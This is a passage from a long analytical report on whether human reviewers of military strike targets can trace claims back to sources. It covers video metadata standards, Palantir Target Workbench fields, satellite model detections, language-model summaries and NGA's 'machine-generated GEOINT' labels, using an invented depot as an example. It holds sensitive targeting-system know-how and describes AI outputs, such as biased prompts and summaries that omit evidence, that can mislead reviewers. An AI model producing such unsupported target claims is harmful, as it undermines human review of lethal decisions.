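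The standard also "allows inclusion" of a small picture of the target, called an image chip, as quoted in West Ridge Systems' *VChip* (2022), the documentation for a programming library. The chip is for operators who cannot receive the video, and a sender can embed it or link to a stored image. The library accepts chips in the entries of a track as well as in single detections. A chip for each point would help in the example of the overtaking truck, because the pictures would change from a truck to a van halfway along the line.

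"Allows" makes the chip optional, and detection data as a whole seems to be optional too. *GEOINT TRF* (2023), a form from the Pentagon's Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC), marks a minimum set of video metadata as required and lists ST 0903 separately. ImpleoTV's *MISMMS General Info* describes a test tool that requires the minimum set to be present and regularly refreshed, but checks the context of detection data only when there is some. A form and a vendor's tool are weaker evidence than the standards themselves.

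Even complete detection data may arrive without its video. ImpleoTV's *MISB ST 0903 General Info* says detections typically travel inside the drone's other metadata, but ImpleoTV's *MISB 0903 Converter Library*, written for an older revision, says a sender can transmit them as a separate stream, independent of any imagery. The receiver would then have a frame number but not the video it refers to. Senders can also leave detections out. The standard has separate counts for the targets detected in a frame and the targets reported, and ImpleoTV's *VMTI Field Dependencies* requires only that the reported count not exceed the detected count. A reviewer with both counts could see that some detections were missing, but not what they were.

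Radar data has its own NATO standard format, STANAG 4607. Huckins's *Evolution of a Standard* explains that senders can tailor it to carry very detailed data for activities such as targeting, or less detailed data for situational awareness, a general picture of what is where. If a radar feed was set up for situational awareness and someone later uses it to support targeting, the detail a reviewer wants may never have been sent from the aircraft.

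NATO's standard for finished tracks is STANAG 4676. The contents list of its 2014 technical document includes a chapter called "Explanatory Notes on Implementation of Lineage Class" (NATO, 2014), so that edition of the standard had a place for recording where a track came from. "Lineage" might mean the detections behind a track, or only the earlier tracks that a tracker split or joined to make it. In the fusion example, a record of the earlier tracks would be enough to find the 200-meter gap, but not to open the video.

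It is not publicly known whether senders must fill in the lineage. stanag4609's *Standards baseline*, from an independent software project that tries to trace every requirement to an official text, notes that the current STANAG 4676 publications require an official login or licensed distribution. NATO says that the standard was to support situational awareness first and other missions later. The early requirements for evidence may therefore have been light, but that is a guess. NATO's (2022) 192-page implementation guide would probably show whether the lineage is mandatory.

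The National Information Exchange Model (NIEM), an openly published, shared vocabulary for exchanging data between US government systems, requires little of a valid track. In its section for military operations, *TrackType* makes both the identification and the track points optional. A track point, defined by *mo:TrackPointType*, has an optional location and a slot for extensions, but no field for a source detection. Two organizations could agree to put a detection's identifier in the extension slot, but a third would not know to look for it. *A pragmatic foundation for defining a rich semantic model of TRACK*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, argues more broadly that military systems have sophisticated tracking and fusion but no uniform content for sharing the results.

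Converting between formats can lose more information. Beaufays and colleagues could carry each detection's confidence into a general format for moving objects, but one version of that format cannot store the height of a target's boundary. Someone designing a conversion for map users might reasonably drop the frame number too, since it isn't needed on the map.

### Thinned and expired tracks

Stored tracks take up a lot of space, so databases often keep only a sample of the positions. In its advice on static properties, Palantir says that if a builder marks a property as static, Foundry's position database can sample it less often than live properties "when compressing or downsampling tracks". Palantir does not give the sampling rate there, or say whether users can see that a track has been thinned.

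Suppose a truck reports its position every second and the database keeps one position a minute, so an hour's 3,600 observations become 60. The truck normally drives at 10 meters per second, but it stops at the depot's gate for 40 seconds between two of the stored positions. Those positions are 200 meters apart instead of the usual 600. The reviewer sees a truck driving slowly past the depot and cannot tell that it stopped, although the stop may be why an analyst connected the truck to the depot.

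Thinning does less harm to an analyst's ability to find the source video. If each observation originally had a frame number, one number a minute is still enough to find the recording and play it from there. Marking the video's identifier as static would be riskier. The identifier stays the same while one drone follows the truck, but if a second drone takes over, the database might not keep enough values to show when the change happened. That matters because a handover is a likely moment for a tracker to pick up the wrong vehicle.

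Old positions can also disappear. Foundry's default "hot" storage eventually deletes observations, and builders can set a time after which they no longer appear on screen. "Cold" storage keeps them for as long as the organization's retention policy allows, but Palantir says some workflows have only limited support for reading it. For troubleshooting, Palantir also lets builders open the dataset behind a position feed from Pipeline Builder, the tool they use to set up the feed. That dataset may still have positions that are missing from the map. A reviewer who wanted to know whether the truck stopped at the gate would probably have to ask an engineer to look.

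## A target object and the intelligence attached to it

When an analyst proposes a strike on Harbor Road Depot, the proposal needs its own record, separate from the building's. In Target Workbench, Palantir's application for managing targets, this record is the target object. It tracks the proposal from identification through approval and strike to damage assessment. Users attach the supporting intelligence to it as separate "intel items". The public evidence for this comes from Palantir's 2023 brochure and its current documentation for Gotham's programming interface, not from any military unit's own setup.

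### The board and its columns

Target Workbench is built around something like a Kanban board, where each card represents a target and moves from one column to the next. Palantir's *Create Target* lists five default columns.

| Column ID | Meaning |
|---|---|
| DRAFT | Identified target |
| PLAN_DEVELOPMENT | Prioritized target |
| PLANNED | In coordination |
| EXECUTION | In execution |
| CLOSED | Complete |

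None of these is named after vetting or validation, the two checks in US doctrine. Staff might do both while a target is "in coordination", or an organization might add columns for them. Palantir mentions "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval" as columns an imagery analyst might see, and it lists approvals as a separate setting for sensitive targets or contexts. Organizations can also rename columns. Palantir's *Load Target Board* shows an example where EXECUTION appears as "IN PROGRESS", and the sample board in its *Create a Target Board* has a single column called "DONE". A reviewer therefore has to know how the organization set up its board to interpret a target's column.

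The brochure also describes four parts of a target that matter for drill-down. The profile is a tab for extra information, the location can be fixed or follow an object's live position, the intelligence section contains the attached evidence, and the activities list is a history of changes.

### What the target record has to contain

A program that creates a target can fill in thirteen fields. Palantir marks nine of them as optional.

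| Field | What it contains | Optional? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | What the target is called | No |
| Target board | The board it appears on | No |
| Column | Its stage on that board | No |
| Security | Markings that control who may see it | No |
| Description | Free text | Yes |
| Target type | A category such as "Building" | Yes |
| Underlying object | The identifier of the Gotham object being targeted | Yes |
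| Location | Up to three sources of position | Yes |
| Target identifier | A reference number or custom label | Yes |
| Symbol code | A code for a standard US military map symbol | Yes |
| Priority subtype | A label to match against a list of high-priority targets | Yes |
| Aimpoints | Particular points to strike | Yes |
| Detection reasoning | How an algorithm or AI model found the target | Yes |

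The four required fields set the target's name, its place on the board and who can see it. None of the thirteen fields holds intelligence, which a program adds afterwards with a separate request. The errors Palantir lists for creating a target cover an invalid map symbol, a mismatched location, a problem with the security settings and a lack of permission, but not missing intelligence. Palantir also does not say that a new target must start in DRAFT, although an organization's approval settings might prevent a program from putting one straight into EXECUTION.

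The underlying object is the most useful optional field for a reviewer. Palantir's *Create a Target*, which documents an older version of the same request, describes it as the object being targeted. If the analyst fills it in, the reviewer can go from the target to that object, such as a building, and then try to trace the object's name and function. Otherwise, the reviewer has only the target's name and whatever someone typed in or attached.

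Palantir made this link compulsory in its Defense Ontology, a separate set of standard object types for military software. According to Palantir's *Target*, every target in that ontology "must link to one targetable entity". This rule might not suit a board where analysts record suspected targets before anyone has created objects for them.

Even with the link in place, the target has its own name, type and description. In the older documentation, the sample target is named "Enemy Building" and described as "Known enemy building." This is placeholder text, but it shows how a target can repeat a conclusion without the evidence for it. Palantir does not say that correcting the function on the depot's own record would also change the wording on the target.

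The priority subtype deserves some suspicion for a similar reason. The software determines a target's urgency by matching its subtype against the high-priority target list. An analyst who enters the depot as rocket storage could give it a higher priority than one who enters it as general storage, based on the same evidence. A high priority reflects how much the commander wants to strike that type of target, and a reviewer should not take it as confidence that the depot belongs to that type.

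### Three sources for one location

A target's location can come from coordinates that someone enters, from a track, or from an object that supplies positions (Palantir calls this a geotrackable entity). What a reviewer finds when tracing the location back depends on which of these was used.

Coordinates entered by hand are not linked to a source record. Palantir's example includes latitude, longitude, three measures of height and an estimate of the error in meters, but no image or method of measurement. The Joint Staff's standards require an analyst who derives new coordinates for a facility to cite the method, so a user of Target Workbench would have to record the method elsewhere, such as in the description or an intel item.

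To trace a track to its sources, the reviewer has to follow a series of observations back and work out which sensor made each one, which can be difficult. A target object has its own position, so the reviewer can look for the data source record behind it.

Palantir allows combinations, and its example contains all three with no explanation of which one the map would use. If the depot's typed coordinates were at the gate and the building object's position were at the center of the roof, 60 meters away, the reviewer would need to know which one the map was showing.

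If the location comes from an object, the software requires that object to be the one the target is linked to, or the request fails. This prevents the depot from taking its position from the fertilizer warehouse down the road, unless someone has merged the two objects. Palantir documents no such check for tracks. If an analyst pasted in the track of a truck that had visited the depot, the target's location might follow the truck while the target kept the depot's name and intelligence.

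Each aimpoint can have its own coordinates, track and object, so aimpoints need checking separately even when the target's overall location is correct.

### What an intel item contains

According to Palantir's *Create Target Intel Target*, an intel item needs an identifier, a name, a domain, a valid time and an intel type. The description, location, confidence and source are optional. The location is a circle, specified by a center and a radius, that shows the area where the target is.

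The domain is the kind of intelligence, chosen from eleven values:

- SIGINT, signals intelligence, and two of its branches: COMINT, from communications, and ELINT, from other electronic signals such as radar
- IMINT, from imagery, GEOINT, from imagery and other geographic data, and FMV, from full-motion video
- OPIR, from infrared sensors on satellites
- HUMINT, from people, and OSINT, from openly available sources
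- ALL_SOURCE, for a combination, and OTHER

A reviewer can see from the domain that a claim about the depot came from a person rather than a satellite, but not which report it came from. An analyst can also satisfy the requirement with "OTHER".

The valid time is harder to interpret because Palantir doesn't define it. For the interview about the depot, it could be the day the source last visited, the day of the interview two years later, or the day the agency issued its report. Palantir says Target Workbench can warn users about the "decay time of intelligence". If the warning counts from the valid time and the analyst entered the date of the interview, the software would treat a two-year-old sighting as fresh.

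The intel type determines whether the item leads to another record. It can take several forms, but Palantir's published examples use only "geotimeObservation", which contains the identifier of a whole track rather than a single observation, despite its name. A reviewer who opened the track would have to use the valid time to find the relevant moment, and Gotham's default search would miss anything more than a week old.

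Other types probably exist for the detections, photographs and documents that, according to the brochure, users can attach. An attached document would be the most useful to a reviewer, provided it is the original report and not a summary.

#### Is the source a link?

The optional "source" field probably holds free text rather than a clickable link. Palantir defines it only as a string, meaning a piece of text. Gotham's object identifiers are also strings, but Palantir explains that a program can use them to load objects. It gives no such explanation for "source", and its sample value is "Example source".

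Free text can still be useful if the analyst enters a report's serial number, because the reviewer could then search for it in the system that holds the report. A developer might make the screen turn such numbers into links. But the software would also accept "Interview report" or "Partner agency", and the reviewer would then have to ask colleagues which report it was.

The text may not always reach the screen either. Palantir's *Load Target* shows what a program receives when it opens a target, including the intel items. The sample item has the same name, date and track as the one in the sample creation request, but the source is missing. The example may simply omit it, as with the sample reply for an object's properties.

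An intel item is attached to the whole target record, as a file is to a building, and none of its listed fields identifies the claim it supports. The Defense Ontology allows more specific links. Palantir's *Intelligence* describes how a piece of intelligence can be linked as supporting evidence to a functional assessment, a collateral damage assessment or an assessment of change, and can also be linked to its producers. With those links, a reviewer could start from a judgment such as "ammunition storage" and see only the evidence for it. The links are also optional, so someone would still have to create them.

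### A confidence of 3

The confidence field takes a number. Palantir's example is 3.0, but the company doesn't give the scale, so this could mean moderate confidence out of 5, low confidence out of 10, or very low confidence as a percentage.

The best clue to the scale is again the Defense Ontology, where confidence runs from 1 to 5 and organizations must convert any other system to that scale. The example value of 3.0 would fit, but Target Workbench uses a different schema, and nothing in the documentation shows that the two share a scale. Palantir also doesn't say which end is high, though most people would assume 5.

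Converting NATO grades to a single score from 1 to 5, with 5 as the best, can introduce errors and lose information. NATO forces commonly grade a report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The best number is 1, and 6 means that nobody can judge whether the information is true. A program that copied the number without reversing it would mark the most credible reports as the least credible. A 6 also has no obvious place on the five-point scale, and a single score cannot record reliability and credibility separately.

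Two items can have the same score for unrelated reasons. Suppose a model detects a truck in a video with a score of 0.6, and an importer multiplies that by 5 to get 3. An analyst also enters 3 for the interview about the depot, after finding it plausible but unconfirmed. The video's score is about whether some pixels show a truck, and the interview's score is about whether a person told the truth. A reviewer can't sensibly compare or average them, and would need the original grades to see why.

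### Changed and removed items

Attached intelligence can change after a reviewer has seen it. Palantir's *Modify Target Intel Target* documents a request that edits one or more items and returns only the updated items' identifiers. The example includes no reason for the edit and no earlier value. It also omits the source, and Palantir does not explain whether an omitted field keeps its old value or becomes blank.

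To remove an intel item from a target, a program sends the item's identifier and receives an empty reply, according to Palantir's *Remove Target Intel Target*. Gotham can refuse the request if the user lacks permission, but Palantir doesn't specify what level of permission is needed. *Delete Target* states that a user needs "OWN" permission to remove a whole target, which the software then archives. The documentation for intel items doesn't mention archiving.

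The activities list might fill this gap. Palantir says in its brochure that the list tracks changes to the target, such as moving it between columns or editing its battle damage assessment fields. If a change to an intel item counts as a change to the target, it would appear there too, but Palantir doesn't confirm this. Nor does it say whether an entry includes the old value, the person's name or a reason. Since the list tracks changes, there is no reason to expect it to show whether a reviewer opened any of the evidence.

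Another application may not be able to display the list. The index beside Palantir's *Map basics* includes requests to create, modify and remove intel, but none named for reading activities. Someone reviewing the target in a different application might have to return to Target Workbench to see the target's history.

### One target with four items

Suppose an analyst creates a target for Harbor Road Depot, links it to the building and describes it as ammunition storage. The target has four intel items, all invented for this example.

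| Item | Domain | Valid time | Confidence | Source | What the reviewer can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck stops at gate | FMV | Three days ago | 4 | Blank | The truck's track |
| View of loading bay | IMINT | Last week | 5 | "Satellite image" | The attached image |
| Visitor saw shells inside | HUMINT | Last month | 3 | "Interview report" | Nothing beyond the text |
| Caller mentions a delivery | COMINT | Last week | Blank | Blank | Nothing beyond the text |

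Half of the items lead to a record. The reviewer opens the image and confirms that the building has a loading bay and that the coordinates fall on the right roof. The track goes to the gate, as the analyst said. Neither record shows what is inside the building, since trucks and loading bays are normal at any warehouse.

The case for ammunition depends on the other two items. Only the interview mentions shells, and nothing in its text shows that the visit was two years ago. The caller may have been talking about fertilizer. So the reviewer can check the parts of the case that hardly anyone would dispute, but has only two short pieces of text for the disputed part, a gap that a count of working links would not show.

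Nor are the four items necessarily independent, since the analyst may have gone looking for a truck because of the phone call.

If the agency withdraws the interview report and a colleague deletes that item, the target has three items left, two of which still open. The target's description still calls it ammunition storage unless someone edits that too. A reviewer the next day might find the deletion in the activities list, if the list covers intel items and they think to look. The intelligence section alone would give them no reason to suspect that the strongest evidence had been removed.

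### Should the source be optional?

A mobile rocket launcher may leave its firing position within minutes, which is a good reason not to require every field at the start. If an analyst needs 20 seconds for each of the nine optional fields, completing them all first would keep colleagues from seeing the target for three minutes. Palantir markets Target Workbench for "time-sensitive and constrained" decisions, for which a rough entry that colleagues can improve is better than a complete one that arrives too late.

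The application also has to accept material from many systems. A radar feed may have no confidence score, and a message from another unit may not include its source. If the software required these fields, an importer would have to make up values. A made-up confidence of 3 is worse than a blank because the reviewer can't tell that it was made up. Some sources are also too sensitive to name on a widely shared target.

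A reviewer cannot tell why a source field is blank. The analyst might not have known the source, might have withheld it or might have been in a hurry. Requiring the analyst to enter a link, "withheld" or "unknown" would take a few seconds and let the reviewer see which it was. The analyst might still not answer honestly, but the answer would be harder to overlook than an empty space.

The argument from speed also gets weaker as a target moves across the board. An organization could let analysts create incomplete drafts but require a source for each important claim before the target reaches "in coordination". Palantir says customers can configure approvals and warnings, so they may be able to enforce something like this, or at least tell staff to check. Its public documentation does not describe a setting that makes an intel item's source compulsory at a particular column. A commander might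 accept a missing source for a moving launcher, but the depot will still be there tomorrow, so there is time to find and read the interview report.

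## A target detected by a model

An analyst built the target for Harbor Road Depot by choosing a building and attaching intelligence to it. A target can also begin with a model's detection, before anyone has looked at the image. According to CSIS, computer-vision models on the Maven Smart System label possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, each appears in a yellow box, and users can validate the labels. The record behind each box is not public. The closest evidence is a satellite company's sample detection and Palantir's documentation, neither of which describes a military deployment.

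### What a detection contains

Maxar, a satellite imagery company now called Vantor, sells the output of its image models as data files. Maxar's *Object Detection (Inference)* includes a sample record for a single car in Colorado.

| Field | Sample value | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Four corners in longitude and latitude | Find the spot in the image |
| Class | Car | Compare the label with the picture |
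| Confidence | 0.52 | Compare it with other detections from the same model |
| Image identifier | 1040010093CBF900 | Find the image in Maxar's catalog |
| Image address | A link to a color version of the image | Open the image |
| Time | March 23, 2024, 17:38 UTC | See how old the image probably is |
| Model and version | Vehicle, 1.3.0 | Look for test results |
| Order | A long number | Find the request that produced the detection |

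A reviewer needs the image identifier and the box to see the pixels behind the label. Without the box, they would have to search a whole satellite image for one car. If the identifier were missing, they could search an archive for images of that place at that time. This might work for satellites, which pass over only occasionally, but drone video would also require a frame number or a very precise time. The reviewer could find the right pixels without the class, confidence or version, but wouldn't know how the model had classified them.

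The sample box measures about 5.7 by 2.4 meters on the ground, about the size of a car. If each pixel covered 50 centimeters, the car would be about 11 pixels long and 5 wide. From those pixels, a reviewer could probably confirm that it was a vehicle, but might not be able to identify the type any better than the model could.

The reviewer also has to be able to open the image. By default, Maxar delivers the detections without the image, and customers who want both pay extra. The link in the sample leads to Maxar's own server, but Maven operates on classified networks, according to CSIS. If someone imported only the detections into such a network, the link would probably fail, and the reviewer would need a local copy of the image with the same identifier. According to Vantor's *Ordering Object Detections*, orders placed through the company's website expire after two weeks, so a builder who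 planned to download the images later might have to order them again.

#### The choices behind a detection

Maxar's customers choose which of five models to run on an image, and each model has its own list of classes. The vehicle model's list includes "Cargo Truck", while the military equipment model's includes "Military Truck" and "Mobile Missile/Rocket Launcher". The same truck at the depot's gate could get a civilian label from one model and a military label from the other. Neither list has a class for vehicles the model can't classify. A reviewer who sees "Military Truck" should find out whether anyone also ran the vehicle model.

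Customers can also limit the search to part of an image, or use a mask that keeps only vehicles on land. The mask would drop a truck on a ferry. An empty area on the map may mean that there were no trucks, that the mask removed them or that nobody ran a model there. A reviewer can't tell which from the detections alone, but Maxar includes a copy of the customer's request with each delivery. The reviewer could use the order number in a detection to find that request, if the importer kept both.

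#### Palantir's version of a detection

Palantir has published a standard type for detections, *Overhead CV Detection*, in its Defense Ontology. It has fields for the bounding box, the class, the model, the kind of sensor and a confidence label of HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW. All of these fields are optional, and so is the link from a detection to its image. The link is also optional from the image's side, in *Overhead Imagery*. In *IMINT*, the general type for intelligence from images, the image file and its web address are optional too.

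A developer could use these types to take a reviewer from a box on the map to the pixels, but the schema makes every link optional. Even with the links, the confidence label loses detail because Palantir does not give the cut-offs. If one organization starts MEDIUM at 0.5 and another at 0.6, Maxar's car would be MEDIUM in the first and LOW in the second. The schema also has no separate field for the model's version, although a developer could put it in the same text as the model's name.

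These types may also be out of date. Palantir's later list of Defense Ontology types still includes IMINT but no longer includes Overhead CV Detection or Overhead Imagery. Palantir intends its types as templates that organizations can extend, so a military customer could keep the old detection type or write a new one.

### Why a label has no source report

The claim that the depot stores shells came from a person, and the interview report records what they said. If a model labels a truck outside as a rocket launcher, there is no equivalent report, because the model produced the label from the image. The image is the closest thing to a source, but drilling down might instead take a reviewer to the model version or a written explanation, and each is useful for a different purpose.

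The reviewer can check this label only by opening the image, which may show launch tubes, a crane, or a shape too blurred to identify.

Looking up the version can help the reviewer find out how often the model is right in general. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces most of the US government's intelligence from imagery and maps, has an accreditation program for such models, which it describes as a standardized evaluation framework. The version number would be much more useful if it linked to an accreditation report.

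Even good test results need careful interpretation, because they depend on what was in the test. A model might find 90 percent of real launchers and wrongly label 2 percent of other trucks as launchers.

- In a test with 500 launchers and 500 other trucks, it produces 450 correct launcher labels and 10 wrong ones. About 98 percent of the labels are right.
- In a region with 10 launchers and 2,000 other trucks, it produces 9 correct labels and 40 wrong ones. About 18 percent are right.

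Only the share of trucks that are launchers has changed. A reviewer who applied the test report's 98 percent to the region would be badly wrong. The model's confidence score may not correct for this, because a score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against similar images from the same kind of place.

A written explanation is the easiest of these to read but the weakest evidence. An image model like Maxar's outputs a box, a class and a score, but no reasons. If the screen shows a sentence like "long cylindrical load consistent with launch tubes", a person or a language model probably wrote it. The sentence could point the reviewer to the right part of the image, but it may not describe the calculation that produced the label. A language model could write an equally convincing sentence about a truck carrying pipes.

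A reviewer could at least read the formula behind the depot's threat label. An image model uses a huge number of learned weights, so seeing them would not help the reviewer decide about one truck.

### The "detectionReasoning" field

When a program creates a target in Target Workbench, it can fill in an optional field called "detectionReasoning". Palantir's published example contains the following:

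| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Detection type | AI_AUTO_DETECTION |
| Algorithm name | "Example Algorithm" |
| Agent version | 1.2.3 |
| Time | April 11, 2025, 10:00 UTC |
| Location | Coordinates, heights and error estimates, all zero |
| Reasoning | A sentence citing "unusual heat signatures" in the area |
| Language model | "LLM Model v1.0" |
| System prompt | "Identify potential targets in the area." |
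| Task prompt | "Analyze satellite images for unusual activity." |
| Debug logs | "Debug log example" |

The example has neither an image identifier nor a confidence score. The full schema may include them, since Palantir's examples can omit optional fields. A developer who copied the example exactly would give the reviewer an explanation and a model name but no direct link to the source image.

The values are placeholders, but suppose the sentence about heat appeared on the target for Harbor Road Depot. The reviewer would want to know which image showed the heat, how hot the building was and what temperature would have been usual. A boiler or afternoon sun on a metal roof could explain the heat. The reviewer would have to search for the image by place and time, but Palantir does not explain whether the time is when the satellite took the image or when the software ran. If the software ran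 six hours after the satellite took the image, searching at the wrong time might turn up a different image or none.

A reviewer seldom knows exactly what a supervisor told a human analyst to look for, but the exact prompt given to a model could be available. "Identify potential targets in the area" implies that there are some. A language model might respond with doubtful candidates that it would have described as ordinary warehouses if asked to list every building and its likely use. A reviewer who can see the prompt can take this into account, or ask someone to run the model again with a more neutral one.

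The debug logs could conceivably contain the image identifier, the score or the model's full output, but Palantir does not specify what they should include. Software engineers usually write such logs to find faults, so a targeting officer may not be able to interpret them.

Another limit is that a target can have a list of aimpoints but only one "detectionReasoning" entry. Suppose a satellite model detects a launcher on Monday and a drone model detects it again on Tuesday. The program would have to record only one detection, describe both in the same sentence, or attach the second as an intel item. If it overwrote Monday's entry with Tuesday's, the reviewer might not know how the target was first found.

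A blank detection reasoning field is as ambiguous as a blank source, because an analyst may have found the target without a model, or the importing program may not have filled the field in. Palantir's target type in the Defense Ontology has no field for detection reasoning, so a developer using it would have to store the explanation with the targeted object or the linked intelligence.

### Summaries and labels from language models

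Language models can also add a layer between the reviewer and many reports at once. CSIS quotes unpublished Palantir documentation describing Maven Threads, a tool for analyzing documents that users upload. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. In a March 2026 blog post that CSIS describes, Palantir gave an example in which Maven received detections from an outside AI system and an AI assistant answered questions about them in ordinary language.

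Suppose a language model reads 40 reports about Harbor Road Depot and writes, "The depot stores ammunition, and truck traffic has doubled since March." A reviewer needs to check these two claims in different ways.

The model can cite a source for the first half. If it cites the interview report, the reviewer can open that report and find the sentence about shells, along with the date of the visit, which the summary left out. A working link may also lead to a report that mentions the depot but not ammunition, or to one that only repeats the interview.

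A more useful test splits a summary into single statements and has people compare each one with the passage it cites. The share of statements that the passages fully support is a measure of citation accuracy. Even when this share is high, many summaries can contain a mistake. If each statement has a 95 percent chance of being supported and errors are independent, a summary of ten statements has about a 60 percent chance of being fully supported. At 99 percent per statement, that chance rises to about 90 percent. For a target, one statement may matter far more than the other nine, and the overall rate does not show whether that one is correct.

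Even perfect citations would not show what the model left out. If one of the 40 reports came from an inspector who walked through the building last week and saw only fertilizer, a summary could omit it while correctly citing the other 39. To catch this, the reviewer needs a list of the documents the model received, ideally with the uncited ones marked. The summary also depends on which documents the user chose to upload, and will probably be about ammunition if every report mentions it.

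The second half of the sentence, about truck traffic, is harder to cite because no single record supports it. Suppose the model received 12 truck detections from four satellite images in March and 24 from eight images in April. The number of detections doubled because there were twice as many images, and the average was three trucks per image in both months. Links to all 36 detections would not show this. The reviewer would need a count of the images, including any in which no trucks were detected.

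Some generated text is shorter and harder to recognize as generated. With a tool like Maven Logic, a builder could have a language model read each report and choose the building's function from a fixed list. The reviewer would then see "ammunition storage" in the same place as a function entered by an analyst. To check it, they would need the report, the prompt and the list of options. If the list included "ammunition storage" and "barracks" but not "agricultural warehouse", the model may have chosen the closest option available rather than the correct one.

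If the agency withdraws the interview report, the summary of the 40 reports keeps its claim about ammunition until someone runs the model again.

It is unclear whether Maven's users can easily make these checks. CSIS describes what the language-model tools do but does not say whether their answers include citations, or whether a citation opens a whole document or the exact passage. A well-designed interface would open the whole document at the cited passage.

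### NGA's label for machine-made intelligence

NGA has taken the simpler approach of labeling machine-produced intelligence. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, its director at the time, described the label in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Each product is surrounded by a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know that no person had worked on what they were reading, so they could judge the risk and ask questions. ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site, dates the standard disclosures to June 2025.

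According to Whitworth, the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine did the exploitation of the image (working out what is in it) or the dissemination (sending out the result). The distinction matters to a reviewer because perhaps nobody has looked at the pixels if a model identified the truck at the depot, whereas somebody has if a person identified it and software only distributed the product. Whitworth also called the labeled products "100 percent machine-generated", which seems inconsistent with a matrix that separates the two steps, so a reader should check the matrix and not rely on the heading.

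An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software generates the disclosure from information included in the product. This makes the disclosure harder for an analyst to forget, but it can only be as accurate as that information. NGA declined to release the template or its full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the disclosure includes the model's version, the model's score or the image identifier. A reader could learn from the parts Whitworth described how much people were involved, but not whether the truck is a launcher.

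The label may also get lost when a detection leaves the product. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits NGA Maven, the agency's part of the program, with sharing data, models and detections with partners for use in their existing tools. A detection in a partner's database is a row of values without the visible border of a finished product, so the partner would have to store the disclosure in a field and show it on screen. Palantir's published detection type has no such field, although anyone who sees an entry for the detection model can infer that a machine was involved.

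Human work without the label can also depend on models. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker said in June 2026 that computer vision runs on an image before an analyst studies it and helps the analyst know which images to look at. An analyst might then write the whole report on the depot by hand. But if the model had not flagged an image of farmers loading fertilizer, the analyst may never have opened it, and readers could not tell from the report that it was missed.

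Baker also said that NGA structures analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. This should help if the observations are right, and Whitworth also wanted experienced analysts to coach the models. But suppose an analyst who had read the two-year-old interview marked the trucks at the depot as ammunition carriers, and NGA used those marks to train its next model. The model might then give the same label to trucks in a new image. A reviewer would see an analyst and a model agreeing, with a recent date on the detection, even though both labels came from one person's visit to the depot. To discover this, the reviewer would have to trace the detection back to the data NGA used to train the model.

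## An attribute entered or changed by an analyst

An analyst who has read the interview report can type "ammunition storage" directly into the depot's record. In Foundry this is a user edit, a change to an object by a person or an application, which the software stores separately from the incoming source data. The reviewer sees a single value for the building's function, even when the analyst and the source disagree. This account of Foundry relies on Palantir's documentation and posts on its user forum, which describe the options available to a builder but not the settings on any military system.

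### How Foundry stores an edit

Users edit objects through actions that a builder defines, such as a form called "Change function". According to Palantir's *How user edits are applied*, submitting the form immediately changes the copy of the object that users search and view. Foundry also queues the edit, and a service called Funnel later writes it to permanent storage. Funnel does this whenever new source data arrives, or every six hours if there are only edits to save.

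An analyst's edit doesn't change the source dataset. Palantir's *Funnel batch pipelines* explains that Funnel matches source changes to user edits by primary key, the identifier that a row shares with its object, and saves the result in a merged dataset. Users can't open the merged dataset, so a reviewer can't inspect it to see where the analyst's value replaced the register's.

Palantir's older storage system kept edits in a "writeback dataset" with its own permissions. Someone with access only to the source data saw the object without any edits, according to Palantir's *Allow users to edit objects and links*. Two people could therefore see different functions listed for the same building. Palantir planned to retire that system after June 30, 2026.

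### When the source and the analyst disagree

By default, an edit overrides the source. Palantir illustrates this with a long table of changes to one object, and the six most relevant steps are shown here. The values are for properties col1, col2 and, in the last two rows, col3.

| Step | Source row | What a user does | What the object shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | val1, val2 | Changes col2 to newVal2 | val1, newVal2 |
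| T4 | Row disappears | Nothing | The object disappears |
| T5 | Row returns: val1, val2 | Nothing | val1, newVal2 |
| T6 | newVal1, val2 | Nothing | newVal1, newVal2 |
| T9 | newVal1, val2, blank | Creates the object again after an earlier deletion, entering only val3 | blank, blank, val3 |
| T10 | newVal1, newVal2, newVal3 | Nothing | blank, blank, val3 |

In the first four steps, the edit affects only col2. The edit reappears when the row does, while col1 still follows the source. The source never changes col2 during these steps, but Palantir says the edit would hold "regardless of any future datasource updates" to the edited property.

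At T9 and T10, even the properties that the user left blank stop updating from the source. Haavard describes a small test with the same result in the forum thread *Object edits conflict resolution strategy not working as expected*. Haavard created an object with one of its two values, then added a matching source row containing both, and the second value stayed blank. Another user replied that creating an object stores all its properties as edits, including the empty ones. That user was unsure how the current storage works internally, but the explanation fits both the test and Palantir's table.

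Now suppose Harbor Road Depot's name and function come from a register of facilities.

| Date | Register's entry | What the analyst does | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Harbor Road Depot, general storage | Nothing | Harbor Road Depot, general storage |
| March 10 | No change | Reads the interview report and changes the function | Harbor Road Depot, ammunition storage |
| April 2 | The keepers remove the entry | Nothing | No building |
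| April 9 | The keepers restore the entry | Nothing | Harbor Road Depot, ammunition storage |
| June 1 | After an inspection, the keepers correct it to Harbor Road Farm Supplies, fertilizer storage | Nothing | Harbor Road Farm Supplies, ammunition storage |

On June 1 the reviewer sees only half of the correction. The new name makes the record look up to date, and a suspicious reviewer might even take it for a cover story.

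The lineage graph would make matters worse. It would show the register's dataset feeding the building type, and Palantir's *Explore artifacts and ontology entities* describes no marking for edited values. The reviewer would naturally conclude that the register lists the building as an ammunition store, which it never has. A reviewer with permission to open the dataset could find the row, read "fertilizer storage" and realize that somebody had changed the value, but would have no reason to look if they trusted the graph.

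The same steps can hide information when an analyst creates a building. Suppose the analyst adds an annex to the depot, enters "ammunition storage" and leaves the owner blank. The register later lists the annex under the same facility number, owned by a regional hospital and containing medical supplies. Under the default rule, the reviewer still sees an ammunition store with no owner. If the hospital later closes the annex and the register drops it, the building stays on the map, because a user-created object does not depend on a source row.

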